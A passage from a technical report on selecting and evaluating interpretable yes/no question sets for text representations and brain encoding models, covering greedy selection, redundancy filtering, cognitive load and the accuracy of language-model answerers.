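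They also don't show that the advantage comes from using readable questions. A model with 35 features has far fewer weights to estimate than one with thousands, so it should need less data whatever the features mean. To control for this, Nastase proposes using the same procedure and the full training data to select 35 dimensions from the language-model features, then fitting both 35-feature models to the small training sets. If they predict equally well, the number of features explains the advantage.

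For a claim about starting from scratch, the remedy is nested selection, which repeats the choice of questions inside each training set:

1. Draw five stories at random from one person's training data, and set the rest aside.
2. Run stability selection on all 606 questions using only those five stories.
3. Choose the ridge penalty by cross-validation within the same five stories, and fit the model.
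4. Measure the correlation on the test stories.
5. Repeat with other random draws of five stories, and average the results.

If the researchers also choose the number of questions or the threshold, they must use only the five stories to do so. They should use the same five stories to choose the baseline's layer and any reduction in its dimensions.

Testing whether the list can be reused requires a different split. Researchers could select the questions using data from seven of the eight people, fit and test the model on the eighth, and repeat this with each person left out in turn. To rule out an advantage from familiar stories, they would also exclude the eighth person's stories from the selection data. Both tests can use the existing recordings and the answers already in the matrix, so the main work is rerunning the regressions.

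## How do greedy selection and redundancy filters choose questions?

Greedy forward selection adds one question at a time, so researchers can stop at exactly the number a reader is willing to examine. With the elastic net and stability selection, they control that number only indirectly, through a penalty or a threshold.

### Adding one question at a time

The procedure needs only the answer matrix, the responses and a budget of $k$ questions:

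1. Start with an empty set.
2. For each question still in the pool, fit a regression using that question and the ones already chosen.
3. Add the question that gives the best fit.
4. Repeat until the set contains $k$ questions.

The usual measure of fit is $R^2$, the share of the variation in the response that the regression explains. Choosing 29 questions greedily from a pool of 674 takes 19,140 regressions, while testing every possible set would take more than 10⁵⁰. The Text Bottleneck Model also selects greedily, but GPT-4 writes the candidates one at a time as the selection proceeds.

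Here is a small answer matrix with three questions: "Does the text mention a place?", "Does the text refer to a location?" and "Does the text mention time?"

| Text | Place | Location | Time | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average response is 3, and the squared differences from it add up to 20. A regression on the place question predicts 5 for texts 1 and 2 and 1 for texts 3 and 4. Its errors are +1, −1, +1 and −1, and their squares add up to 4, so $R^2$ is 1 − 4/20 = 0.8. The location question also scores 0.8, and the time question scores 0.2.

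If the place question wins the tie, the location question adds nothing in the next round because its column is identical. The time question raises $R^2$ from 0.8 to 1. Someone who took the two questions with the best individual scores would choose place and location, and stay at 0.8.

Orthogonal matching pursuit, a method from signal processing, chooses the question whose answers have the largest covariance with the current errors, ignoring the sign, so it doesn't have to refit the regression for every candidate. In the example, the texts that mention a location have errors of +1 and −1, which cancel out, while the texts that mention time both have errors of +1. The method therefore adds the time question too.

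Forward selection and orthogonal matching pursuit can disagree when a candidate overlaps with the questions already chosen. As before, let $r$ be the list of errors and $\tilde a$ the part of the candidate's answers that the chosen questions can't reproduce. With all columns scaled to the same variance, forward selection maximises $(\tilde a^\top r)^2 / (\tilde a^\top \tilde a)$, and orthogonal matching pursuit maximises $|\tilde a^\top r|$. Because orthogonal matching pursuit doesn't divide by $\tilde a^\top \tilde a$, it gives a mostly redundant question a low score even if the question's small new part matches the errors very well.

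Another version replaces $R^2$ with conditional mutual information. This is the number of bits by which a new answer reduces uncertainty about the target $Y$, given the answers already known. If $a_S(x)$ stands for the answers to the chosen questions, the next question is the one that maximises

$$I(a_q(X);\, Y \mid a_S(X)).$$

If the answers and a single response were jointly normal, this rule would always agree with forward selection. For yes/no answers, it can detect relationships that no weighted sum can express. However, it requires estimating how $Y$ behaves for every combination of earlier answers. Twenty questions have more than a million possible combinations of answers, while the brain-imaging stories contain only 154,000 ten-word stretches.

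### How good is a greedy set?

Das and Kempe (2011), in *Submodular meets Spectral*, proved that forward selection satisfies

$$R^2_{\text{greedy}} \ \ge\ (1 - e^{-\gamma})\, R^2_{\text{best}},$$

where $R^2_{\text{best}}$ belongs to the best set of the same size. The number $\gamma$ is called the submodularity ratio. To find it, take some of the greedily chosen questions as a starting point and consider adding a group of up to $k$ others. Add up the improvements that the members of the group would each bring alone, and divide by the improvement they would bring together. The smallest ratio over all such starting points and groups is $\gamma$.

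If no group of questions raises $R^2$ by more than the sum of its members' individual gains, $\gamma$ is at least 1 and the greedy set achieves at least 63% of the best possible $R^2$. If $\gamma$ is 0.4, the guarantee drops to 33%. The guarantee is weaker for orthogonal matching pursuit because the exponent is multiplied by another factor that is at most 1.

The guarantee is weak when some questions are much more useful together than separately. Suppose a voxel responds to the difference between two questions whose answers have a correlation of 0.98. Each question alone explains 1% of the variation, but together they explain all of it. Then $\gamma$ can be as low as 0.02, which guarantees only 2% of the best $R^2$. If a third question explains 5% by itself, greedy selection takes it first, and its first two choices together explain only about 6%.

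This example is probably too extreme to matter much for questions put to a language model. If half the texts get a yes on each question, a correlation of 0.98 means the answers differ on only 1% of texts. The trained answerer in *A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings* disagrees with the language model it imitates on about 4% of answers, so its mistakes would outnumber those differences.

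Duplicates have the opposite effect. In the answer matrix above, the place and location questions score 0.8 each and 0.8 together, so the ratio is 2. Earlier guarantees required every pair of variables to have a low correlation, which a pool of overlapping questions would never meet. Das and Kempe's result is more useful here because correlation between questions doesn't by itself make $\gamma$ small.

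Das and Kempe tested how close greedy sets come to the best set by choosing between two and eight variables from at most 29, few enough to check every set. The data covered house prices, life expectancy in 65 countries, and simulated responses. Forward selection found the best set or nearly so each time, orthogonal matching pursuit did slightly worse, and the lasso did somewhat worse than both. In most cases the theorem guaranteed only about 33% of the best set's score, far less than the greedy methods achieved. But Das and Kempe scored every set on the same data they had used to choose it. Neither the theorem nor the experiment establishes how well a greedy set predicts new data, and choosing from 674 questions gives many more chances to fit noise than choosing from 29 variables.

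### When two questions matter only together

Greedy selection can fail completely when the target is whether exactly one of two questions has the answer yes. A brain response to surprise might work this way. If the questions are "Did the speaker expect good news?" and "Was the news good?", the speaker is surprised when exactly one answer is yes.

| A | B | Surprise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
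| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the four cases are equally common, half the speakers who expected good news are surprised, and so are half of those who didn't. The answer to A alone therefore gives no information about surprise, and neither does the answer to B alone. The two answers together determine whether the speaker is surprised, which is one bit of information.

A greedy procedure based on mutual information gives questions A and B a score of zero in the first round, so it selects any question that scores even 0.01 bits before either of them. If the procedure stops when no question helps, it may stop before adding either. If it had added A by chance, B would have scored a full bit in the next round.

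Linear regression has a deeper problem, because no weighted sum of A and B reproduces the last column, and $R^2$ is zero even with both questions in the set. Das and Kempe's guarantee still holds, but only because the best pair also scores zero. We can add a column that multiplies the two answers together. A pool of 674 questions has 226,801 such products, which need no further answers from a language model but create many more opportunities for chance matches. Adding the question "Is the speaker surprised?" is better, but somebody has to think of it.

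### Choosing the next question from the answers so far

Information pursuit, which Geman and Jedynak introduced in 1996, selects questions separately for each text, much as a player does in a game of twenty questions. It begins with the question that carries the most information about the label. Each later question is the one that maximises

$$I(a_q(X);\, Y \mid \text{the answers this text has given so far}).$$

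The formula resembles the one for a shared set, except that the shared-set formula averages over all the answers a text might have. Suppose the task is to identify an article's topic. If the answer to "Is the article about medicine?" is yes, the next question might be about the heart. If it is no, the next might be about sport. Each article gets two questions, whereas with a shared set containing the same questions, every article gets all three.

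In *Interpretable by Design*, Chattopadhyay, Slocum and colleagues (2022) used the method to identify 200 species of bird from 312 yes/no attributes. For a photograph of a great crested flycatcher, the first five answers left four likely species. The next two questions were about the colour of the breast and back, and after nine questions the program was 99% confident. It averaged 14.7 questions per photograph and was 76.7% accurate, compared with 76.8% when it used all 312 answers.

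The results on text are less encouraging. To sort news headlines and their short descriptions into ten topics, the program could ask whether each of 1,000 words was present. It asked about 199 questions on average and reached 71.2% accuracy, compared with 71.7% when it asked all 1,000. It needed so many questions because a typical item contained fewer than nine of the words, so almost every answer was no and revealed little. The resulting explanations are long, even if each step is easy to read. A fine-tuned language model reached 86.5%, and Chattopadhyay and colleagues attribute the gap to single-word questions, which ignore how the words are arranged.

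After a few answers, hardly any training text has exactly the same history of answers, so estimating the probabilities required training a generative model. A successor method, introduced in *Variational Information Pursuit for Interpretable Predictions* (Chattopadhyay, Chan and colleagues, 2023), trains a network to pick the most informative next question directly. *Enhancing Performance of Explainable AI Models with Constrained Concept Refinement* (2025) describes another shortcut. Under certain assumptions, information pursuit is closely related to orthogonal matching pursuit, and a simple projection can replace calculating mutual information.

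Other successors change the pool of questions. *Learning Interpretable Queries for Explainable Image Classification with Information Pursuit* (2023) alternates between training the network and revising the questions. In one version of *Conformal Information Pursuit for Interactively Guiding Large Language Models* (2025), a language model receives the answers so far and suggests what to ask next, so nobody has to write a pool in advance.

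Information pursuit is still greedy, and it would also give A and B a score of zero at the start. Chattopadhyay and colleagues say that finding a general guarantee for the method is an open problem. They prove that it needs, on average, at most one more question than the optimum if every yes/no function of the input is available as a question and the input determines the label. But a pool of readable questions contains only a tiny fraction of those functions.

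A short chain of questions chosen for one text often explains a single decision better than a long shared list, but it doesn't represent a collection of texts. Two texts that received different questions don't have complete answer vectors to compare, and an encoding model needs an answer to every question for every text. Brain responses also have no single label that a chain of questions could narrow down. Most of the uses in this report therefore need a shared set of questions.

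### Three ways to judge redundancy

Greedy selection rejects a question that adds no information about a particular target. Researchers who want a general representation have no such target, but they can shorten the list by comparing the questions' wording or answers, or by asking a language model which questions are relevant.

The CQG duplicate filter compares wording, so it can run before anyone has answered a question. But as the example of high and low blood pressure showed, similar wording needn't mean similar answers. These are invented counts for 1,000 passages from novels:

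| Pair of questions | Yes to both | Yes to the first only | Yes to the second only | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Does the text describe a happy event?" / "Does the text describe a sad event?" | 10 | 190 | 140 | −0.14 |
| "Does the text contain quotation marks?" / "Does somebody speak?" | 290 | 10 | 10 | 0.95 |

A wording filter may well drop one of the questions about happy and sad events, even though the answer to one does little to predict the answer to the other. It would probably keep both questions in the second pair, although they are nearly interchangeable in this collection. Raising the similarity threshold keeps more pairs like the happy and sad events, but also more paraphrases. Sun and colleagues do not report testing how their choice of threshold affects the result.

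Comparing answers would handle both pairs correctly, but the results apply only to the texts compared. A question dropped as a duplicate in novels could be essential in podcast transcripts, where people speak throughout but quotation marks may be absent.

Correlations between pairs also miss redundancy that is spread over several questions. Suppose 20% of texts mention a mother, 20% mention a father, and the two are independent. "Does the text mention a parent?" has a correlation of only 0.67 with each, so a filter that removes questions correlated above 0.8 would keep it. Yet a regression on both explains 89% of the variation in its answers. Predicting each question from all the others is therefore better than checking them in pairs.

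Filters can wrongly discard questions whose answer is rarely "yes". Suppose that 5 of 1,000 hospital notes record a penicillin allergy and 8 others record that the patient is expecting twins. The two questions have the same answer on 987 notes, so a filter that counts matching answers would treat them as 98.7% identical. Their correlation is about −0.01, so a filter that uses correlation would correctly treat them as unrelated. Correlation also fails if the sample is too small. A random sample of 200 notes has about a 37% chance of containing no allergy, in which case the allergy question's column would be all zeros and a filter would discard it as uninformative.

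Greedy selection can also leave out the allergy question. Even if an allergy raises some outcome by a full standard deviation, the question explains only 0.5% of the variation, because so few patients have one. A question that half the patients answer yes to explains 1% with an effect only a fifth as large. A wording filter might discard the allergy question because it resembles "Is the patient taking penicillin?", even though confusing the two could be fatal for the patient.

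A language model could use background knowledge about the importance of allergies to keep the allergy question, even if few notes mention one. Benara and colleagues tested this kind of filter on collections of film reviews, news articles, messages expressing emotions, and financial news. GPT-4 wrote 25 questions for each collection, and the researchers combined them into a list of 100. For each collection, GPT-4 then picked the relevant questions from the full list, about 26 on average. The score was the average distance between texts from different classes minus the average distance between texts from the same class. Filtering raised the score from 0.095 to 0.191. The gain was large for financial news (0.084 to 0.292) and small for emotions (0.046 to 0.057).

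The doubled score is weaker evidence than it seems. GPT-4 had written 25 of the 100 questions for each collection and kept about 26, so it may simply have recognised which ones were about films or finance. A comparison with the original 25 would have tested this, but Benara and colleagues report none. Deleting irrelevant questions also raises the score, even if the useful ones stay the same. If texts from different classes disagree on 22 answers and texts from the same class on 20, the distances are √22 and √20, which differ by 0.22. Deleting questions that account for 15 of the disagreements in both cases leaves √7 and √5, which differ by 0.41. A regression could already have given those questions a weight near zero, so it would gain less from the filter.

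Filtering for relevance also doesn't remove redundant questions. Two wordings of "Is the reviewer disappointed?" are both relevant to film reviews, so the prompt gives GPT-4 no reason to drop either. A language model may also reject a question that predicts well for reasons nobody expects, just as neuroscientists underrated the question about technical vocabulary. Sun and colleagues saw no improvement when they pruned the example-based questions this way.

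### Little direct evidence on which method is best

None of the studies of text questions discussed so far compares greedy selection, sparse regression and a language-model filter on the same pool. Benara and colleagues used the elastic net for brain responses and GPT-4's judgement for clustering, so their results don't show which selects better questions. Das and Kempe did compare greedy methods with the lasso, but on a few dozen economic, social and simulated variables.

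The closest comparison is in *Forty Questions* (2026), which identifies language models by their one-word answers to questions, such as one about a bird or a dessert. It chose questions greedily from a pool of 66 using half of each model's answers, then tested them on the other half. With five questions, the greedy set identified the correct model 62.0% of the time, compared with 38.8% for random sets. The figures were 81.1% and 67.5% with ten questions, and 97.1% and 92.7% with 25, so greedy selection helped most when there were few questions. The paper acknowledges that the advantage would probably be smaller for models outside the panel.

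When the two halves of the data swapped roles, only four of the first ten questions stayed the same. Many questions carried similar information, so small differences between samples determined which were selected. A greedy list can thus predict well even if another sample would have produced a mostly different one. A question's absence from the list is therefore poor evidence that the question is unimportant.

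On current evidence, the safest approach for a general question set is to use similar wording only to flag possible duplicates, and to drop a question only if the others also predict its answers on a large sample. Someone who knows what the representation is for should review the rare questions separately, because every automatic method here except the language model's judgement tends to undervalue them.

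## How many questions are needed, and how specific should they be?

The 29 questions that Benara and colleagues kept predicted one listener's brain responses better than an older set of 985 features. Judging how similar two sentences are seems to take a hundred times as many questions. *A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings* varied the number of CQG questions and found that agreement with people's similarity ratings kept improving until about 3,000.

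Part of this gap arises because the two figures reflect different standards. With 29 questions, the brain model beat a baseline but still fell short of the full pool, while 3,000 is the point where improvement stops. Far fewer questions can also beat a baseline at sentence similarity. In Oda and colleagues' system, the most general questions (at most 400) scored 66.94, compared with 65.20 for the 10,654 example-based questions (with a separately trained answerer).

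A fairer comparison is the number of questions needed to preserve a given share of the full performance. The 29 questions preserve 87% to 90% of it. For sentence similarity, Oda and colleagues' 861 second-level questions preserve 94% of what their largest set achieves, so the gap is at most about thirtyfold. It might be smaller still if the similarity questions were selected for the task. The elastic net picked the 29 for their target, whereas Sun and colleagues only shortened the answer vector.

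### Breadth and noise

Even a tenfold gap needs explaining. The breadth of the target and the noise in the data are both plausible reasons, but they are inferred, because no experiment here separates their effects.

The brain model predicts one kind of response to one kind of text, so it doesn't need a question about contract law if the stories never mention contracts, or a question that draws a distinction the scanner can't detect. A general measure of similarity has to work for sentences on any subject, and a specific question applies to few of them. If a typical question gets a yes for 1% of texts, and describing a text well takes 30 yeses, the set needs about 3,000 questions.

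Benara and colleagues also used far more questions for a broader task, matching search queries with documents. They had GPT-4 write 2,000 questions. The mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the correct document always comes first, was 0.45, compared with 0.77 for the word-matching formula BM25. They report no result with fewer questions, so this doesn't show that the task needed 2,000.

Noise matters because a brain model must estimate weights for every question. With eight delayed copies of each answer, 29 questions require 232 weights for each summary component of the brain data, and 674 require 5,392. The training data contain 27,449 time points. Under ordinary least squares with independent time points, eight useless weights would increase the prediction error by about 8/27,449, or 0.03% of the noise variance. The gain per question is not much larger, since the 29-question model's correlation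 of 0.122 means that it explains only about 1.5% of the variation, an average of 0.05% per question. Many of the remaining questions may therefore add little more information than error. This calculation is rough, because the ridge penalty reduces the error from extra weights and the dependence between time points increases it.

The sentence similarity test has no such weights. The program compares two answer vectors directly, and every question counts equally. A poor question can dilute the effect of the useful ones, but it can't cause overfitting. To isolate the effect of breadth, one could repeat the test with sentences about a single subject and see whether performance levels off sooner.

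### Counting the questions a reader must examine

Computing costs no longer provide much reason to keep the set small, but the reader's limited attention does. Sun and colleagues estimated that answering questions about 8.8 million passages with GPT-4o-mini would cost $48,859 for 2,000 questions and $244,551 for 10,000. With their trained answerer, the estimates were $13 and $41.

To measure the demand on it, Sun and colleagues define *cognitive load* as the number of questions answered yes for both texts. In the notation used earlier,

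$$\text{load}(x, y) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i(x)\,a_i(y).$$

The load measure is adapted from COGAM, which counts the visual chunks in an explanation. Over seven collections of sentence pairs, the average load was 449 for the CQG questions and 1,467 for the paper's version of the example-based questions. At five seconds per question, a reader would need about 37 minutes with CQG, or two hours with the example-based set, to find out why two sentences count as similar. Simple counts of word fragments have a load of 6, but their similarity score is 56.22, compared with 77.60 for CQG.

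Using fewer questions reduces the load almost in proportion. Wang and colleagues estimate from Sun and colleagues' published curves that 1,000 CQG questions have a load of 43 and score 75.24. A reader would do about 90% less work, and the score would drop by 3%.

Raising the threshold for a yes also reduces the load, but Sun and colleagues found that it lowers the quality of the representation. They suggest that users choose a threshold to suit their purpose. Someone making a quick decision might accept a cruder comparison in exchange for a shorter list. In experiments by Oda and colleagues, performance on sentence similarity, clustering and retrieval peaked at a threshold of around 0.3 and then gradually declined, while the load fell steeply as the threshold rose. There is therefore little reason to go below 0.3. Oda and colleagues also warn that a very low threshold produces yeses where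 a person would say no.

In the similarity method of Tang and colleagues, only the $k$ closest of 8,855 questions count as yes, so $k$ sets the number of yeses for each text. They tried values of $k$ from 8 to 1,024. Performance usually peaked at about 128 or 256, then levelled off or fell slightly, which they attribute to redundancy. A set may therefore need thousands of questions to cover a field even if a few hundred yeses are enough for each text.

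### Specific questions for computing, general ones for reading

Oda and colleagues try to keep the precision of a large set without making people read it. They arrange the questions in a hierarchy:

1. The program starts from the 40 broad clusters mentioned earlier and splits every cluster into five, three times over, which gives further levels of 200, 1,000 and 4,996 clusters.
2. At every level, a language model writes ten questions per cluster with the contrastive prompt from CQG. After filtering, 861 questions remain at the second level, 3,462 at the third and 13,914 at the fourth. For the broadest clusters the prompt includes twice as many positive texts as for the narrowest, so that the questions don't fit only one corner of the cluster.
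3. A language model rewrites each question as a statement. Another model then estimates how likely the statement is to entail each statement from the larger cluster one level up. The most probable match becomes the question's parent.
4. When a person wants to know why two texts are similar, the program replaces each shared question with its parent and lists each parent only once.

If 12 shared questions have five parents between them, the load falls from 12 to 5. The program still compares the texts using the specific answers, so the replacement does not affect performance.

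The levels scored as follows with a threshold of 0.5. The first-level count is an upper limit because 40 clusters with ten questions each give 400 questions before filtering.

| Level | Questions | Sentence similarity | Clustering | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | at most 400 | 66.94 | 26.27 | 6.39 |
| 2 | 861 | 74.28 | 32.61 | 16.71 |
| 3 | 3,462 | 78.77 | 36.93 | 27.29 |
| 4 | 13,914 | 79.27 | 38.04 | 31.62 |

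Oda and colleagues plotted performance against load for each level. Deeper levels performed better but had a higher load, and the fourth level's load was nearly identical to that of the ordinary CQG questions. Moving from the third level to the fourth raised the load sharply but improved performance only slightly, so they consider the third the best compromise. Replacing questions with their parents reduced the load further, especially at deep levels and low thresholds.

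Their preference is well founded for sentence similarity, where the third level keeps 99% of the fourth level's score with a quarter of the questions. It also has close to the 3,000 questions at which Sun and colleagues saw improvement stop. The third level is less attractive for retrieval, where it loses 14% of the score and the second level loses nearly half. These losses fit the argument about breadth, since retrieval often depends on specifics such as a protein's name.

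The replacement also has a weakness, because a parent is a fair summary only if it follows from the specific question. Oda and colleagues found that, for many pairs of levels, more than 67% of the links had an entailment probability above one half, but a sizeable minority did not. This figure may be optimistic, because the same model chose and checked the links. The program also accepts the best available parent, however poor the match.

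In the paper's example, someone asks at what level blood pressure is too low, and a passage answers. For both texts, the answer to "Is the information provided related to health or medical conditions?" is yes. The program replaces this question with its parent, "Does the article discuss physical or anatomical concepts?" A text about health needn't discuss anatomy, and the original question better explains why the texts match. Since the system can answer the questions at every level, it could show a parent question only when the answer to it is yes for both texts, and otherwise keep the specific question.

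### General or specific, when the number is the same?

The deeper levels contain more questions and more specific ones, so the table can't show which of these improves performance. Oda and colleagues therefore randomly sampled questions from the deeper levels to match the number at the higher levels. They repeated this five times and compared the scores on sentence similarity.

General and specific questions performed about equally well with a threshold of 0.3, but general ones tended to do better at 0.7, particularly when there were few questions. Oda and colleagues explain that at a high threshold, nearly every specific question is answered no. A question answered yes for 1% of texts gives at most 0.08 bits of information about a text, while one answered yes for 20% gives up to 0.72 bits. If two texts each have only a few yes answers from a small set of questions, they may have none in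 common, and the program can't distinguish a loosely related pair from an unrelated one.

This is a good reason to start with general questions when the list must be short and its use is unknown. It's a weaker reason when the use is known, because the specific questions were a random sample. A radiologist choosing 30 questions for chest X-rays would not pick them at random, and one precise question about a sign of pneumonia could be more useful than several broad ones about health.

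### What cognitive load leaves out

Cognitive load is easy to calculate, but it counts questions and doesn't measure whether people understand them. If the answerer said no to every question, the load would be zero, the best possible value, but the representation would be useless. Cognitive load is therefore informative only alongside a measure of performance, and Sun and colleagues and Oda and colleagues report both.

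The load also counts every shared question equally, regardless of how hard it is to read or how informative it is. Sun and colleagues compare a study of cocoa and cognition with a study of dark chocolate and blood pressure. For both, the answer is yes to "Is the article intended for educational purposes?" and to a question about whether the research used data from human participants. Each question adds 1 to the load, though the answer to the first would be yes for a great many articles. In practice, few people would read 449 questions. They would look at the first ten or so, and the load doesn't measure how good those ten are.

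Nor do the shared yeses fully explain a similarity score. Sun and colleagues measure similarity by the cosine, which for answers of 0 and 1 is

$$\cos(x, y) = \frac{\text{load}(x, y)}{\sqrt{n_x n_y}},$$

where $n_x$ and $n_y$ are the numbers of yeses for each text. Two texts with 600 and 700 yeses that share 449 have a similarity of 0.69. If they had 1,200 and 1,300 yeses and shared the same 449, it would be 0.36. A reader needs to know where the texts differ as well as what they share, but the load doesn't count the differences.

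The version that Oda and colleagues introduce for clustering has another problem. It counts only the questions that get a yes for every text in a cluster, so large clusters will tend to have a low load even if many questions describe them well. For example, if a question gets a yes for 90% of the texts on some subject and the answers are independent, the chance that all 50 texts in a cluster get a yes is only 0.5%.

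Comparing different kinds of representation by their load is harder still. Wang and colleagues' LDIR uses anchor texts instead of questions and needs far fewer dimensions. Cutting the anchors from 500 to 200 lowers its sentence similarity score by less than 1 point, to 81.99. To calculate a load, Wang and colleagues set each text's 25 highest similarities to 1 and the rest to 0. With 500 anchors, this binary version had a load of 14 and a score of 75.87, which looks better than 1,000 CQG questions on both measures.

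But each unit of load is now a passage to read, and its connection with the text can be obscure, as it was for the anchor about the star sign Cancer. Wang and colleagues tried to make the similarities more specific by using separate encoders trained on grammar, meaning, sentiment and inference. This version scored 61.39 on three sets of sentence pairs, compared with 74.44 for CQG. They consider how best to measure interpretability an open question.

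None of these comparisons tested readers. Oda and colleagues say they inspected only a sample of their questions and call for a fuller human evaluation. Researchers could show people the shared questions for two pairs of texts, without the texts themselves, and ask which pair is more alike. Accuracy and reading time would show whether 40 general questions help more than 400 specific ones, and whether replacing questions with their parents makes the explanation clearer as well as shorter.

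## Do the answers measure what the questions say?

The answers must be right for a list of shared questions to explain why two texts are similar, or for a regression weight to be interpretable. If the answerer answers yes to "Does the sentence describe a physical action?" whenever a sentence has a lively verb, as in "prices jumped", then the weight on that question measures lively verbs. Singh and colleagues accept that inaccurate answers would compromise the interpretability of their model.

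Random mistakes do less harm than systematic ones. Suppose a voxel's response is 1 unit higher, on average, for sentences that describe an action. If a quarter of the yeses are random mistakes and every no is correct, the measured difference shrinks to 0.75 but still reflects actions. If the mistakes are all on sentences about money, the question's weight will partly reflect money, and the regression will not show this.

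### Wrong answers and unclear questions

Benara and colleagues tested answerers on 54 classification datasets, each of which pairs labelled texts with a yes/no question, such as whether a text involves crime or contains irony. The answerers were the small open models from the brain study and an OpenAI model, which the paper calls GPT-3.5 in one place and GPT-4 in another. Benara and colleagues describe the average accuracy as fairly high, with the OpenAI model only slightly ahead. Accuracy was lowest on the question of whether a text is about math research, at close to 50%, no better than guessing. The texts for which the correct answer was no came from other quantitative fields, such as chemistry, and were full of numbers and notation, so the models answered yes to most of them.

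These results are for models from 2024, and newer ones would probably do better. The test was also harder than the brain study in one respect, because its texts averaged more than 50 words and some exceeded 1,000, whereas the answerer in the brain study read ten words at a time. But the test didn't include the 29 selected questions, so the accuracy of the answers to them is unknown.

Low scores can come from unclear questions as well as from model errors. One of the 54 questions is whether a text "is a more objective description of what happened", without specifying what the text is being compared with, so people would disagree about the answer too. "Is the sentence grammatically complex?", one of the 29, is similarly unclear because a reader might judge complexity by subordinate clauses, word order or just length. The map of this question's weights closely resembles the brain's language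 network, so the answers evidently track something that matters to the brain, but the map can't show which meaning of "complex" the answerer used.

Other questions are clear, but the text doesn't contain the answer. A ten-word excerpt can begin and end in the middle of a sentence, like one that Benara and colleagues use in a prompt, "he takes too long in there getting the pans from". It could be a character's complaint or the narrator's own remark, and only the surrounding words would settle which. Yet "Does the sentence include dialogue?" has the second-largest average weight of the 29 questions. Singh and colleagues expect inaccurate answers to become less of a problem as language models improve. That is reasonable for plain mistakes, but a better model would still need a longer excerpt here.

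If the only possible answers are yes and no, a no to "Does the patient smoke?" for a hospital note may mean that the patient doesn't smoke or that nobody recorded whether they do. "Does the note state that the patient smokes?" has a definite answer, but its column measures what doctors write down. Researchers could also let the answerer reply "can't tell" and give that reply its own column.

### A bias towards one answer

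The models were too ready to answer yes about math research. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found a tendency in the other direction. He gave five models two-way questions about legal texts, such as whether a contract clause is valid or void. Each question came in several wordings. The model had to choose between the two options, give a yes or no ("Is this clause valid?"), or answer whether it agreed or disagreed that the clause was valid. The table, calculated from his counts for the English texts, gives the share of answers that reject the claim, in this case that the clause is valid:

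| Model | Two options | Yes or no | "Do you agree…?" | "Do you disagree…?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14% | 41% | 33% | 59% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 20% | 62% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 12% | 29% | 25% | 53% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 48% | 63% | 62% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 63% | 58% | 57% |

The texts are the same in every column, so the differences come almost entirely from the wording. Braun's counts don't support his conclusion that the models favour the word "no", whatever it means in context. A no to "Do you disagree?" accepts the claim, so a preference for "no" should make rejections rarer in the last column than in the first, but they are more common for all five models. The models seem to reject a claim more readily when asked about it directly.

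It's unclear which column is closest to the truth. In the two-option wording, the option that accepts the claim always came first, and a model may tend to pick the first option. Braun reports that the extra rejections were often but not always correct. He found no consistent pattern in German or Polish. Legal texts may also be unusual.

The main lesson for a question set is that a question's wording helps determine which cases get a yes. Clear cases will get the same answer under most wordings, but the answer for a borderline case, such as whether "downtown" counts as a specific place, may change with the wording.

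### Answers from a smaller, trained model

For large question sets, researchers usually use a cheaper answerer that imitates a language model. As mentioned earlier, *A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings* estimates a cost of $244,551 with GPT-4o-mini and $41 with a trained answerer. Using GPT-4o-mini would take 4.4 billion calls, and the larger GPT-4o would cost $7.3 million. Of the $41, $31 is for training answers from GPT-4o-mini, and the rest is for renting a graphics card for about 126 hours.

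The trained answerer has a small network for each question, $C_i$, which reads only the encoder's embedding of the text, $\text{Enc}(x)$, and turns it into a score. The entry in the answer vector is

$$a_i(x) = 1 \ \text{ if } \ \sigma\big(C_i(\text{Enc}(x))\big) > \tau, \ \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise,}$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes the score into the range from 0 to 1 and $\tau$ is the threshold. Training adjusts only the small networks and leaves the encoder as it was. If two texts have the same embedding, they therefore get the same answers to all 9,614 questions, whatever the questions are about. A column headed "Does the text mention a date?" looks like the result of checking the text for a date, but the answerer has only checked the embedding for signs of one.

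Half the training texts for each question came from the cluster that produced the question, and most of the yes answers are probably there, so a network can also do well by recognising the cluster's subject. For a question about drugs for high blood pressure, it might learn to recognise articles about the heart. The test texts came from the same kind of sample, so the test wouldn't expose this shortcut. A text on another subject that mentions these drugs, such as a wedding speech, might reveal it.

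Benara and colleagues instead fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model, to answer all 674 questions at once, using LLaMA-3 8B's answers for about 123,000 ten-word stretches. This adjusts the network that reads the words, so the answers don't depend on a fixed embedding. On the test stories, 88.5% of RoBERTa's answers matched LLaMA-3's. The average test correlation fell only from 0.114 to 0.111. The researchers attribute the small drop to each prediction drawing on many questions and stretches, which makes individual mistakes matter less. That's reassuring for prediction, but someone interpreting the weight of a single question can't rely on the other questions to offset mistakes in its answers.

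### What 96% agreement hides

The trained answerer of Sun and colleagues agreed with GPT-4o-mini on 96% of the test answers. High agreement is easy to reach when yes is rare. Only about 12% of the answers in this test were yes, so a program that always answered no would have scored 88%, even though its columns would contain only zeros. Benara and colleagues report 88.5% agreement with LLaMA-3 but don't report how many of its answers were yes. If fewer than 11.5% were, always answering no would have scored higher.

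Sun and colleagues report separate figures for the yeses in their appendix:

| Questions | Agreement | Score for always answering no | Share of GPT-4o-mini's yeses found | Share of the trained answerer's yeses that match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQG | 96% | 88% | 97% | 74% |
| Example-based | 93% | 83% | 94% | 72% |

The trained answerer answered yes in nearly every case where GPT-4o-mini did, but GPT-4o-mini answered no in about a quarter of the cases where the trained answerer answered yes. The second figure matters most for explanations, because a reader who examines the questions that two texts share looks only at the trained answerer's yes answers.

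The training method probably accounts for much of the problem. To keep the small networks from always answering no, Sun and colleagues made errors on true yeses count about 7.5 times as much as errors on true noes. Let $p$ be the probability that GPT-4o-mini would answer yes, given the embedding. With a weight of $w$ on the yeses, the output that minimises the expected penalty is

$$\frac{wp}{wp + 1 - p}.$$

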